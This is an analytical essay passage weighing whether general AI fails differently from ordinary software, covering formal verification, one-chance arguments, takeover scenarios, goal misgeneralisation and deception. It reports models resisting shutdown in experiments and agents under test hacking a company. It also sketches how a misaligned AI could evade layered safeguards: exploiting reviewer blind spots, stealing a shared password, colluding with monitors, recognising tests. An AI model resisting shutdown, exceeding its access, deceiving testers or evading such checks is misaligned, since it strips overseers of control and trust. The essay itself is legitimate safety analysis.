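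The experiment fits neither of the two kinds of failure that Yampolskiy compares. The software did not malfunction, since it did what its users asked, and nobody broke through any protection, since the owners made the change themselves. A patch could not remove the danger without spoiling the product, because the program has to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them.

In all these cases the possible harm depended on what people had connected the system to, or what they could do with its output. Williams and Yampolskiy similarly argue that an autonomous weapon, which kills when it works properly, can do far more damage in an accident than a machine that is dangerous only when it breaks. So the comparison with cybersecurity is more accurate than the word "moderate", since both fields have many small failures and a few enormous ones.

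### Software that must almost never fail

Yampolskiy's aim of zero failures is less unusual than he suggests, because some non-AI software already has to come close to it. Williams-King and colleagues cite an estimate that professional programs contain 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.01 in NASA's software for critical systems. At those rates, a 400,000-line program would have 6,000 to 20,000 bugs if an ordinary company wrote it and about four if NASA did.

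NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that size, or $75 a line. These figures come from sources published between 1996 and 2012, and even NASA has lost missions to software errors. Still, they show that engineers take more care when a failure would be more serious. Yampolskiy may be right that every safeguard eventually fails, but Shrivastava and colleagues, whom Williams and Yampolskiy quote, point out that this hardly matters if the failure would come long after the system is retired.

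A stricter method is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has some property whatever its input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A computer has checked the proof that seL4 does exactly what its specification says. The project took years of expert work, and that much effort has made formal verification impractical for most software.

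AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs and check for crashes. These tests can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since the number of different inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

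For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without crashing or misusing memory, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. A separate program called Rocq checked the proofs, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including the one at line 5957 of libexpat.

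The guarantee covers only the parts of each library that the tests exercise, running as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. It holds only if the researchers' mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. Most desktop computers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86.

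Bugs can also survive just outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a program that its developers had verified with Lean, another proof checker. In 105 million test runs, the program itself never misused memory, but the tests found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

A proof may also be valid but prove the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus describe researchers asking an AI model to translate a deliberately false claim into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. The model's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The proof checker would have found nothing wrong, because it can't check whether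 the translation matches what the researchers meant.

Learned functions make this last problem much harder. Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib, a data compression program, meets its published standard, which was possible because the standard specifies exactly what zlib should do. Nobody has specified what a gorilla looks like in pixels, so even if engineers proved that Google's photo software never crashes on a photograph, it could still label people as gorillas.

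## Would a general AI give its makers only one chance?

The maintainers of libexpat could repair its buffer overflow because the flaw left them unharmed, with their computers, their source code and the authority to release a new version. Yampolskiy's best reason for putting general AI in a separate category is that one of its failures might leave nobody able to make repairs. That failure would differ in kind from an ordinary software flaw, even if such a flaw caused it.

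### How reliable would the system have to be?

The arithmetic is the same as for the firm that one mishap would ruin. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in each trial. A trial is any occasion on which it could fail, such as a day's work or the release of a new version. Over 1,000 trials, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A failure that people can recover from is a setback, but if one failure is final, their chance of surviving all 1,000 trials is about 37%. Raising that to 99% means cutting the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per trial.

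This calculation assumes that each trial carries an independent risk, which may be wrong for AI. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model secretly wants power and would seize it at the first opportunity. If the model doesn't want power, it will pass every trial, so running it 1,000 times carries a total risk of only 1 in 1,000. But the engineers take a new risk whenever they train a model whose motives might differ. The total risk may therefore depend more on how many new models they train than on how long each one runs.

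### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, put the one-chance argument at the centre of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the development of AI into the period before it is powerful enough to kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and the period after, when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that developers can safely test their alignment methods only in the first period, but everyone's life depends on how well those methods work in the second.

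*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, describes people who are thinking of making their co-worker Bob the dictator of their country. They could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

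Developers could instead trick a weak AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to try. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI stupid enough to be fooled. A more capable one could tell a real opportunity from a fake one, partly because it might have built the weapon or escape route itself.

Space engineers face a similar gap between testing and use. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) describes the Mars Observer, a probe NASA launched in September 1992 as part of an $813 million mission. Its builders knew the relevant physics exactly and had earlier probes to learn from. They lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during 11 months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth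 could have reproduced those months exactly, and AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood the probe's valves.

After the loss, NASA put other spacecraft into orbit around Mars. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers won't get that kind of second chance. But he wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human science could overcome all the difficulties of alignment if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

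### What counts as a first critical try?

Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the moment when developers must succeed. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, notes that such tries are common in a loose sense. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water could die if it were poisoned, and couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe. Having only one chance is alarming only if failure is also fairly likely.

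People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, too. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to learn from. He thinks much of the worry about AI comes from a belief that developers can't prepare in this way. That belief needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from there being only one chance.

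He links the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. Until some AI has this ability, people are safe because it would lose. Afterwards they are safe only as long as it chooses not to try. Carlsmith describes four ways in which AIs could come to have the advantage:

| Who could take over | What would have to happen | How people might prevent it |
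| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI, including any copies that share its goals | It tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single AI |
| A group of AIs able to coordinate | They all join the attempt | Rely less on AIs to guard other AIs, and keep them from coordinating |
| Several AIs acting separately within a short period | Enough of them seek power at nearly the same time | Difficult, because blocking their communication isn't enough |
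| Several AIs acting separately over a long period | Enough of them seek power before people have dealt with the earlier cases | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Preventing a takeover by one AI can make a takeover by a group easier. People may need a superintelligent defender to protect their computers from a superintelligent hacker, and a superintelligent overseer to check work they can't follow. No single AI could then take over, but the hacker, the defender and the overseer might be able to do it together. Even AIs that never communicate could act at the same time if a war or a natural disaster gave all of them an opening, or if one made a visible attempt and the others joined in.

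The makers of a general AI might therefore get one chance or many, depending on how powerful it is compared with everyone and everything that could resist it. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI could ever take over on its own, and that this may be achievable. But if companies keep building and releasing more capable AIs, he thinks some group of AIs will probably be able to take over eventually.

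The makers may not know when the first critical try is happening, and it may not be the last, since a still more powerful AI could follow. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader correctly noted that people can survive an endless series of such tries only if the risk shrinks faster than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of the try. But people can still survive a great many tries if the risk shrinks no faster than that. If the risks are 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 3,000 and so on, disaster is certain eventually, but the chance of surviving the first million tries is about 98.6%.

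### Learning from failures that people survive

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He complained that Yudkowsky often blurred the claim that developers have to get the first critical try right with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expected experiments to give plenty of feedback about what works, as in other engineering. Sam Marks, commenting on the essay, added that AIs may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

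An alignment researcher argued along the same lines in the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by changing the story about Bob. There would be many Bobs, each more capable than the last. They would start as interns and perhaps govern a real town and then a province before anyone offered them the country. If they all planned a betrayal, they would have to hide it perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The researcher found this very unlikely and expected failures of growing size along the way, so if the story still ended in disaster, people would have "had many shots and missed them all".

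Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn beforehand, but he doubts that they will learn enough. A shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as it likes, but if the company fails, its founders don't get to run it again. He compares this to France, which drew on its experience of the First World War when it began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortresses, in 1929. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. In 1940 the Germans got through faster than that. France had learned a great deal from the previous war, but it was defeated before it could apply what it learned in this one.

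Some of his readers dispute the history, pointing out that the Line was meant to push a German attack north into the Low Countries. A more serious objection is that Germany was also taking a one-shot gamble, and won. An AI that tried to take over would be gambling in the same way, because people might shut it down if it failed.

How much this helps depends on what people would do after defeating such an AI. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. If the first defeat frightens governments into making further attempts impossible, the total risk stays at 10%. If they go on as before and nine more AIs try, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 65%.

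Yudkowsky and his critics therefore agree that some learning is possible, but they disagree about how much of it would still apply to an AI that could defeat humanity. They would need experiments to settle this, since the arithmetic can't.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early general AI, while mistakes are still survivable. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them notice when they have built a misaligned model and then correct it. They would accept that some failures will happen, provided they can recover from them. The strategy would stop working on a system that could disable the safeguards.

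### Safety as continuing work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt there will be a single decisive trial. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, slowly enough for people to adapt and stay in control.

One of their reasons is that organisations extend trust gradually. Their example is a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important.

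Something like this happened with a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the tests but was useless as an early warning. Narayanan and Kapoor think problems like this explain why hospitals and other cautious users adopt complex AI so slowly.

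Narayanan and Kapoor would treat misalignment much as companies treat cybersecurity, which nobody expects to solve once and for all. Over decades, companies have learned to resist fraudulent emails by combining mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, and these defences can work whether a person or an AI wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar defences around AI systems. They add that developers have an advantage over a deceptive AI, because developers can examine its internal workings and use other AIs to help.

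They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But unlike an asteroid's path, the risk from AI depends partly on people's decisions about what companies will build and how much power their customers will hand over, and no measurement of present systems can reveal those.

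Since surprises are likely, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on making society more resilient. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power. They admit that this position involves a dilemma, because open-source AI could make society more resilient to ordinary harms but could also release a superintelligence that nobody controls.

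Resilience also affects when the first critical try would come. A country with well-defended computer networks and strict checks on orders for dangerous biological materials is harder to defeat, so an AI would need more power before its failure became final. Carlsmith and "AI as Normal Technology" recommend similar measures for resilience, though they disagree about how likely a takeover is.

But people can't rehearse for a superintelligence, the case that matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection to a related plan, in which several superintelligences police one another. They argue that people could test the plan on weaker AIs but would get only one chance to make it work on superintelligences. The same applies to resilience, since a government can test its defences against hackers, storms and present-day AI and still not know whether they would stop a superintelligence.

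### Revisions in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. This exception is large because Yampolskiy expects such a development, perhaps from 2027.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, took the possibility seriously enough to start testing for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research. Kapoor et al. also called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central.

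Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) made a bigger revision in September 2026, after OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. This weakens the argument from gradual trust. The robot in their example was harmless because nobody would give it real power until it had proved itself on errands, but a model under test can do damage before any customer can reject it.

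Kapoor and Narayanan still see the incidents as evidence for continuity. The agents' behaviour became public while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, which is roughly what Marks had predicted in 2022. That is encouraging, though other cases may have gone unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan now think companies would do more good by spending extra money on control, meaning restrictions on what agents can do, than on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with more capable agents, but only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

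Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim is that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, summarises their May 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone* this way. The claim doesn't rule out a first critical try. An AI could become able to win without any sudden jump in its test scores, because people had gradually handed over control of their networks, factories and weapons.

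### Harm that accumulates

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether a final failure has to be a single event. In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, she distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they can no longer cope.

For example, suppose a society can carry on with up to 20 unrepaired failures at a time, such as a corrupted land registry or an election result that nobody trusts. If 12 failures happen each year and people can repair ten, the backlog grows by two a year and reaches the limit after ten years. By then there have been 120 failures, and people could have recovered from any one of them. If they could repair 12 a year, they would never reach the limit.

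So a society can pass the point of no return without any AI having a decisive strategic advantage. It gets plenty of warning, but the warnings help only if people can agree to act on them. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defined a critical try as starting a process that people are unlikely to stop even when it is going badly, because they can't or won't. A country that depends on AI for its banking and food deliveries might be able to switch the systems off but still decide, year after year, that doing so would be too disruptive.

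Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about gradual harm, but they think it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They blame it more on the ordinary pursuit of profit than on the cyberattackers and other hostile groups that are prominent in Kasirzadeh's account. Her argument weakens the claim that there is "only one chance" but supports the fear behind it, because people might have many chances to prevent an irrecoverable outcome and miss them all.

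### Is success all or nothing?

Yampolskiy claims that superintelligence safety can't fail partially. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that the ability to take over is a matter of probability. The odds may rise from one AI to the next, with no moment at which an AI acquires the ability.

Suppose four successive generations of AI have a 1%, 10%, 50% and 95% chance of succeeding if they try to take over. If a misaligned AI in the first generation tries, it will almost certainly fail, and people will have a survivable failure to study. If every misaligned AI waits until the odds reach 95%, there will be no such warning. But waiting is risky for an AI, because developers may replace it with a successor with different goals. An AI with a 10% chance might therefore decide that it would never get a better one. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected the successor to share its goals.

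Some of the protections around an AI can also fail while others hold, which is the idea behind defence in depth. Suppose a company uses a program that blocks forbidden commands, a separate model that reviews the AI's work and a human engineer who approves important actions. If each misses one dangerous action in 100 and they fail independently, all three will miss the same action one time in 1,000,000. Over 1,000 dangerous actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 0.1%, which is below the 1% limit in the earlier calculation.

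Now suppose that a single cause defeats all three safeguards in about 1 in 1,000 attempts. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through then rises from 0.1% to about 63%. A fourth safeguard barely helps if the same cause defeats it too. The company would do better to find that cause and make it rarer.

The company might not know it had this problem. If it tested each safeguard separately, it would find a failure rate of 1 in 100 whether or not the safeguards tended to fail together. To find out, it would have to test all three together. It would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, and about three million to be equally confident that it was below 1 in 1,000,000.

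### How an AI could defeat several safeguards at once

Shared causes of failure are common in ordinary engineering. A power cut can disable both an alarm and the lock it protects, and a company in a hurry may neglect all its safeguards at once. A capable, misaligned AI poses a special problem because it could look for such causes or create them.

The figure of one in 1,000,000 is based on the assumption that dangerous actions arrive at random. An AI that understood the safeguards could choose which action to take and when. If the blocking program misses one obscure command, the reviewing model makes mistakes on very long files and the engineer approves everything on Friday afternoons, the AI could put that command in a very long file and submit it on a Friday afternoon. People who make adversarial examples similarly choose pixel changes that exploit a model's weaknesses.

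It might also attack something that all three safeguards depend on. If one administrator's password controls the blocking program, the reviewing model and the engineer's approval screen, the AI could defeat all three by stealing it. The reviewing model may also be a copy of the AI it checks, with the same blind spots. It might even cooperate with that AI, as in Carlsmith's scenario of AI guards that join the takeover.

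Human intruders already exploit weaknesses in these ways. A spam filter can't, because it has no information about its safeguards and no way to influence them. For a system like that, the calculation for independent failures is reasonable as long as nobody is attacking it and the safeguards don't share an ordinary weakness. As a general AI gets more capable, the calculation becomes less reliable and the failure rate that people can tolerate falls.

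Companies can make their safeguards less alike. Carlsmith suggests relying partly on AI systems that aren't agents and on ordinary technology whose properties people can verify. He also suggests limiting AIs' opportunities to communicate unobserved. He expects that stopping highly superintelligent AIs from coordinating will be difficult, especially where people can't follow what the AIs are doing.

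### An ordinary mistake on Mars

Yudkowsky's example of another spacecraft helps show what the one-chance argument establishes. NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to deteriorate. Its designers had expected that something would eventually need fixing, so they had made its software updatable by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to maintain the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any to correct the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

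Overwriting the wrong piece of software is an ordinary mistake. If the lander had been in a laboratory in California, a technician could have reloaded the program. The mistake was final because the lander was on Mars and the overwrite had broken the only means of repair.

A sufficiently powerful AI could be out of its makers' reach even while running in a building down the road. If it could keep engineers away from its code, they couldn't fix it, whether a typing error, a badly chosen training goal or a hacker had made it dangerous. The one-chance argument supports the view that failures are harder to recover from above some level of power, but it leaves open whether they would have new causes. Nobody knows where that level is, and a more resilient society would raise it. An AI can be general and still fall below it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can do many kinds of work, but OpenAI can still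 retrain it or switch it off.

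## Does a general system fail from different causes?

The update that silenced Viking 1 was an ordinary mistake, though its effect was unusually permanent. If general AI also failed from causes that narrow systems don't share, engineers could learn little about those failures from narrow systems. The classic argument that it would is in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky call the safety of a general system a "qualitatively different" problem. Bostrom still held this view in 2014, when he wrote, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that some profound issues arise only when machines are general enough to replace people across the board.

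### The argument from Deep Blue

A toaster's designers imagine bread going into it and work out what the heating element will do to it. The toaster contains no information about its purpose, so if someone puts a cloth in it, the cloth may catch fire. Nuclear engineers similarly list the events that could happen inside a reactor, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and design the reactor so that none of them causes a catastrophe.

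Deep Blue's programmers couldn't list every chess position because there are too many. A program that stored the move they thought best in each position would also have played no better than they did, and none of them could beat Kasparov. So they gave up the ability to predict Deep Blue's exact moves. They could still predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win, which the rules of chess define exactly.

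A general AI would act in thousands of settings, including some that no human has encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare its behaviour to the millions of things people do to feed themselves, which have little in common except that they end in a meal. They conclude that no short description of safe actions exists. The makers would therefore have to define safe behaviour by its distant consequences, requiring that nothing the system does harms people. This works only if the system can foresee the consequences of its actions. The makers would also have to verify what the system was trying to do, since they couldn't check its behaviour in every situation.

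Deep Blue already had the unpredictability described in this argument, so it is not new to general AI. But Deep Blue's makers had an exact aim and a quick way to measure success. A few lines of code can recognise checkmate, and a team can play hundreds of games and count the wins. Nobody can write a similar test for "does not harm people". If an AI adviser recommended a tax reform, any harm might take ten years to appear, and economists would still disagree about what had caused it.

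But vague aims also cause problems in narrow systems. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter opens with a bank whose mortgage software rejects black applicants, although nobody gave it information about race. It may be using their addresses instead. The software does only one job, yet the bank can't define fairness as exactly as a chess programmer can define checkmate. A general system's makers have this problem in every field, and they can't list the situations in which it will arise.

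The claim that safety must be specified by distant consequences is also open to doubt. A company can forbid an agent to spend more than $50 without permission, or to change files outside one folder, and can check whether the agent obeyed without predicting the long-term effects of its actions. Carlsmith defends a related position in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that slightly wrong motives would be dangerous in an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as it could. But he doesn't think people need to build AIs like that, and he worries less than Yudkowsky and Soares do about systems of intermediate ability.

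Rules have gaps, though, because people write them with particular situations in mind. An agent that isn't allowed to spend more than $50 on a purchase could spend $49 a hundred times. To avoid this, it would have to work out what the rule was for, which takes some of the foresight that Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a safe general AI needs. The same foresight would help an AI with a wrong goal pursue it through many steps.

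### Goals that carry over wrongly

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The usual example is the agent that ignored the relocated coin but still got past the obstacles on its way to the old spot. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres by following a red "expert" bot. When the bot began visiting them in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and ignored signs that it was losing points.

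In both cases the researchers had rewarded the right thing, so the reward needed no fixing. This distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives an example of reward hacking in which an agent earned more reward when it saw fewer dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Its designers could fix that by rewarding wet tomatoes instead.

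*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains why even perfect training data may not be enough. Suppose developers train a model to judge whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The model might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies give the same answers throughout training, but a model that learned the second would approve incorrect code written to fool the engineer.

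Goal misgeneralisation requires very little ability, so a narrow system can show it. Most of the clearest cases come from small game-playing agents. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a simulated mouse that collects keys to open chests. In the levels that reveal its real goal, the mouse can reach at most three chests, so if it carries more than three keys, it has probably learned to collect keys for their own sake.

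Generality makes the fault harder to find. The mouse's designers can generate any number of levels, including some with too many keys, and train it on those. The designers of a general system don't know which situations would reveal a wrong goal, and they can't reliably predict its goals from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, because researchers still know comparatively little about how successive training stages shape an agent's later behaviour.

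Researchers disagree about what happens as systems improve. *A central AI alignment problem* predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to work well in domains far beyond its training but its alignment does not. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks instead that wider training makes misgeneralisation rarer, much as wider experience does in people, and that a model trained on text from nearly every field is unlikely to mistake keys for the point of the game.

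Thorstad is probably right about situations that resemble something in the training data. But the sharp left turn concerns a superintelligence strong enough to ignore people, and no data set can show how such a system would behave.

### The usefulness of power and of staying switched on

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. People want money for many reasons, and Deep Blue protected its queen because a queen is useful in almost any plan. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning they would help with a wide range of final goals. The usual candidates include acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off or changed.

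Thorstad splits this idea into three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would therefore seek it, and the strongest is that they would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI with several goals might hold back for similar reasons.

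Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), sets out an argument that rests on a weaker premise than Thorstad's strongest claim. If agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, and developers can't reliably remove such tendencies before release, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident that a new AI lacks them, and even modest doubt matters when humanity is at stake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is similarly cautious. It argues that there is an incentive to avoid human override but doesn't predict that AIs will act on it.

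*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by Elliott Thornley that shows how the incentive to avoid shutdown arises. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 2 if someone presses its off button. If it leaves the button alone, someone has a 50% chance of pressing it, so the agent can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 units. If it interferes, the chance of a press falls to 10% and the expected result rises to 9.2 units. An agent that cares only about results will therefore interfere. It would press the button itself if it expected to achieve more by being off.

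The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind interfering with the button. Thorstad questions this kind of assumption with a story about his dog, which would rather eat what it has found but drops it when he asks. In the example, an agent that counted interference as a loss of 5 units would get only 4.2 units from interfering, so it would leave the button alone. But a fixed penalty may not be enough when the stakes are higher. If running were worth 100 units, leaving the button alone would yield 51 and interfering would yield 85.2, even after the penalty.

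Experiments have found that some current models resist shutdown, though the cause is disputed. In a 2026 study that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over everything else.

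The models may have resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish the maths. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that the models could comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when the researchers gave a reason for the shutdown, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. They are better explained by unclear instructions, which cause problems in narrow systems too.

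A system can deliberately avoid correction only if it can represent the possibility of correction, plan around it and act to affect it. Deep Blue was designed to win, but it couldn't have resisted being unplugged mid-game because its program represented only chess positions and could choose only chess moves. A narrow agent could learn to avoid shutdown if its game included an off switch. A general agent working on a company's computers is more likely to have access to such a switch, as well as to its own files and its operators' email.

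### When the system becomes the adversary

In strategic deception, a system misleads people because doing so serves its goal. If an AI expected its developers to retrain it if they discovered its goal, it could behave well until they trusted it. *The Veto Variable* distinguishes this from ordinary goal misgeneralisation. An agent that learned the wrong goal in a game has no reason to hide it, but an AI that plans towards an objective of its own may conceal it.

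Narrow systems can mislead people without any such plan. The tomato agent fooled its scoring system without representing it. Poker programs bluff because bluffing wins money, but they deceive only the other players. Volkswagen's diesel cars came closest to the behaviour that worries AI researchers. Their software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. It needed very little intelligence because Volkswagen's engineers had supplied the strategy.

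An AI could invent the strategy only if it knew that people were judging it, could predict what would reassure them and could tell when they were watching. These abilities depend on a broad understanding of people and of the AI's own situation. A narrow system could have them if its job were something like negotiation, but a general-purpose model routinely acquires the relevant knowledge from its training text.

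Deception changes which remedies work. If a fault appears at random in 1% of cases, 500 tests have more than a 99% chance of revealing it. A deceptive AI might instead behave well when it recognises a test and misbehave whenever it doesn't. If it fails to recognise 1% of tests, 500 tests will probably still catch it. If it fails to recognise only one in 100,000, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and running ten times as many tests raises that only to about 5%. Developers would do better to make their tests harder to recognise or to examine the system's internal workings.

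Adding more tests of the same kind, like lengthening a checksum, does little against an adversary. But the AI's ability to recognise tests can improve gradually, so people may not notice when adding tests stops working.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is holding back. *What is the alignment problem?* compares this to a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The caller can't easily find out whether she doesn't know the answer or her employer told her not to give it. Likewise, an AI that does badly at a task may be unable or unwilling to do it, and to prove that it is unwilling, researchers have to show that it could have succeeded.

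### A double standard?

In 2013 a critic of Yudkowsky's institute complained that its supporters expected general AI to fail differently from other software. The critic argued that when narrow AI fails, it usually crashes or halts, and a faulty driverless car pulls over. The supporters, however, expected a general AI to fail by working superhumanly well at everything except what its makers wanted. To take over the world, it would have to solve a long series of hard problems correctly. The critic asked why its makers would succeed in giving it all the abilities it needed for that, and fail only in getting it to do what they meant.

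The critic added that each generation of software had been better than the last at doing what people meant, and that anyone who expected a later generation to be catastrophically worse should explain when and why the trend would reverse.

The complaint is wrong about narrow AI. The spam filter discards a good message without crashing, and the coin-collecting agent ran to the wrong place even though it was fully competent. We would not need a special standard to count the same kind of behavior as a failure in general AI.

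It would not be a strange coincidence if the makers got a system's abilities right and only its goal wrong, because acting in the world corrects mistaken beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct goals. An AI with a false belief about chemistry will find that its experiments fail, and can correct the belief, but its experiments can all succeed even if its goal is wrong.

Understanding an instruction does not give a system a motive to follow it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI that is programmed to make humans happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. The AI would listen to people's protests and understand that its programmers now saw the goal as a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers wanted.

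This reply shows that an AI could understand people perfectly and still ignore what they meant. It doesn't show that this is likely, and it applies better to systems with hand-written goals than to language models, which nobody builds by writing down a goal. Thorstad gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused to consider infecting people and said its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

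Thorstad takes this as evidence that such models are much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. It is some evidence, since training could have produced a model that explained the ethics correctly and still recommended the tumours. But GPT-4o was only answering a question in a chat, with no laboratory and nothing to gain. The shutdown experiment is a harder test in this respect because the models had to act. GPT-5 stopped resisting once it was plainly told to comply, but Grok 4 usually kept resisting.

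### What changes as systems become more capable?

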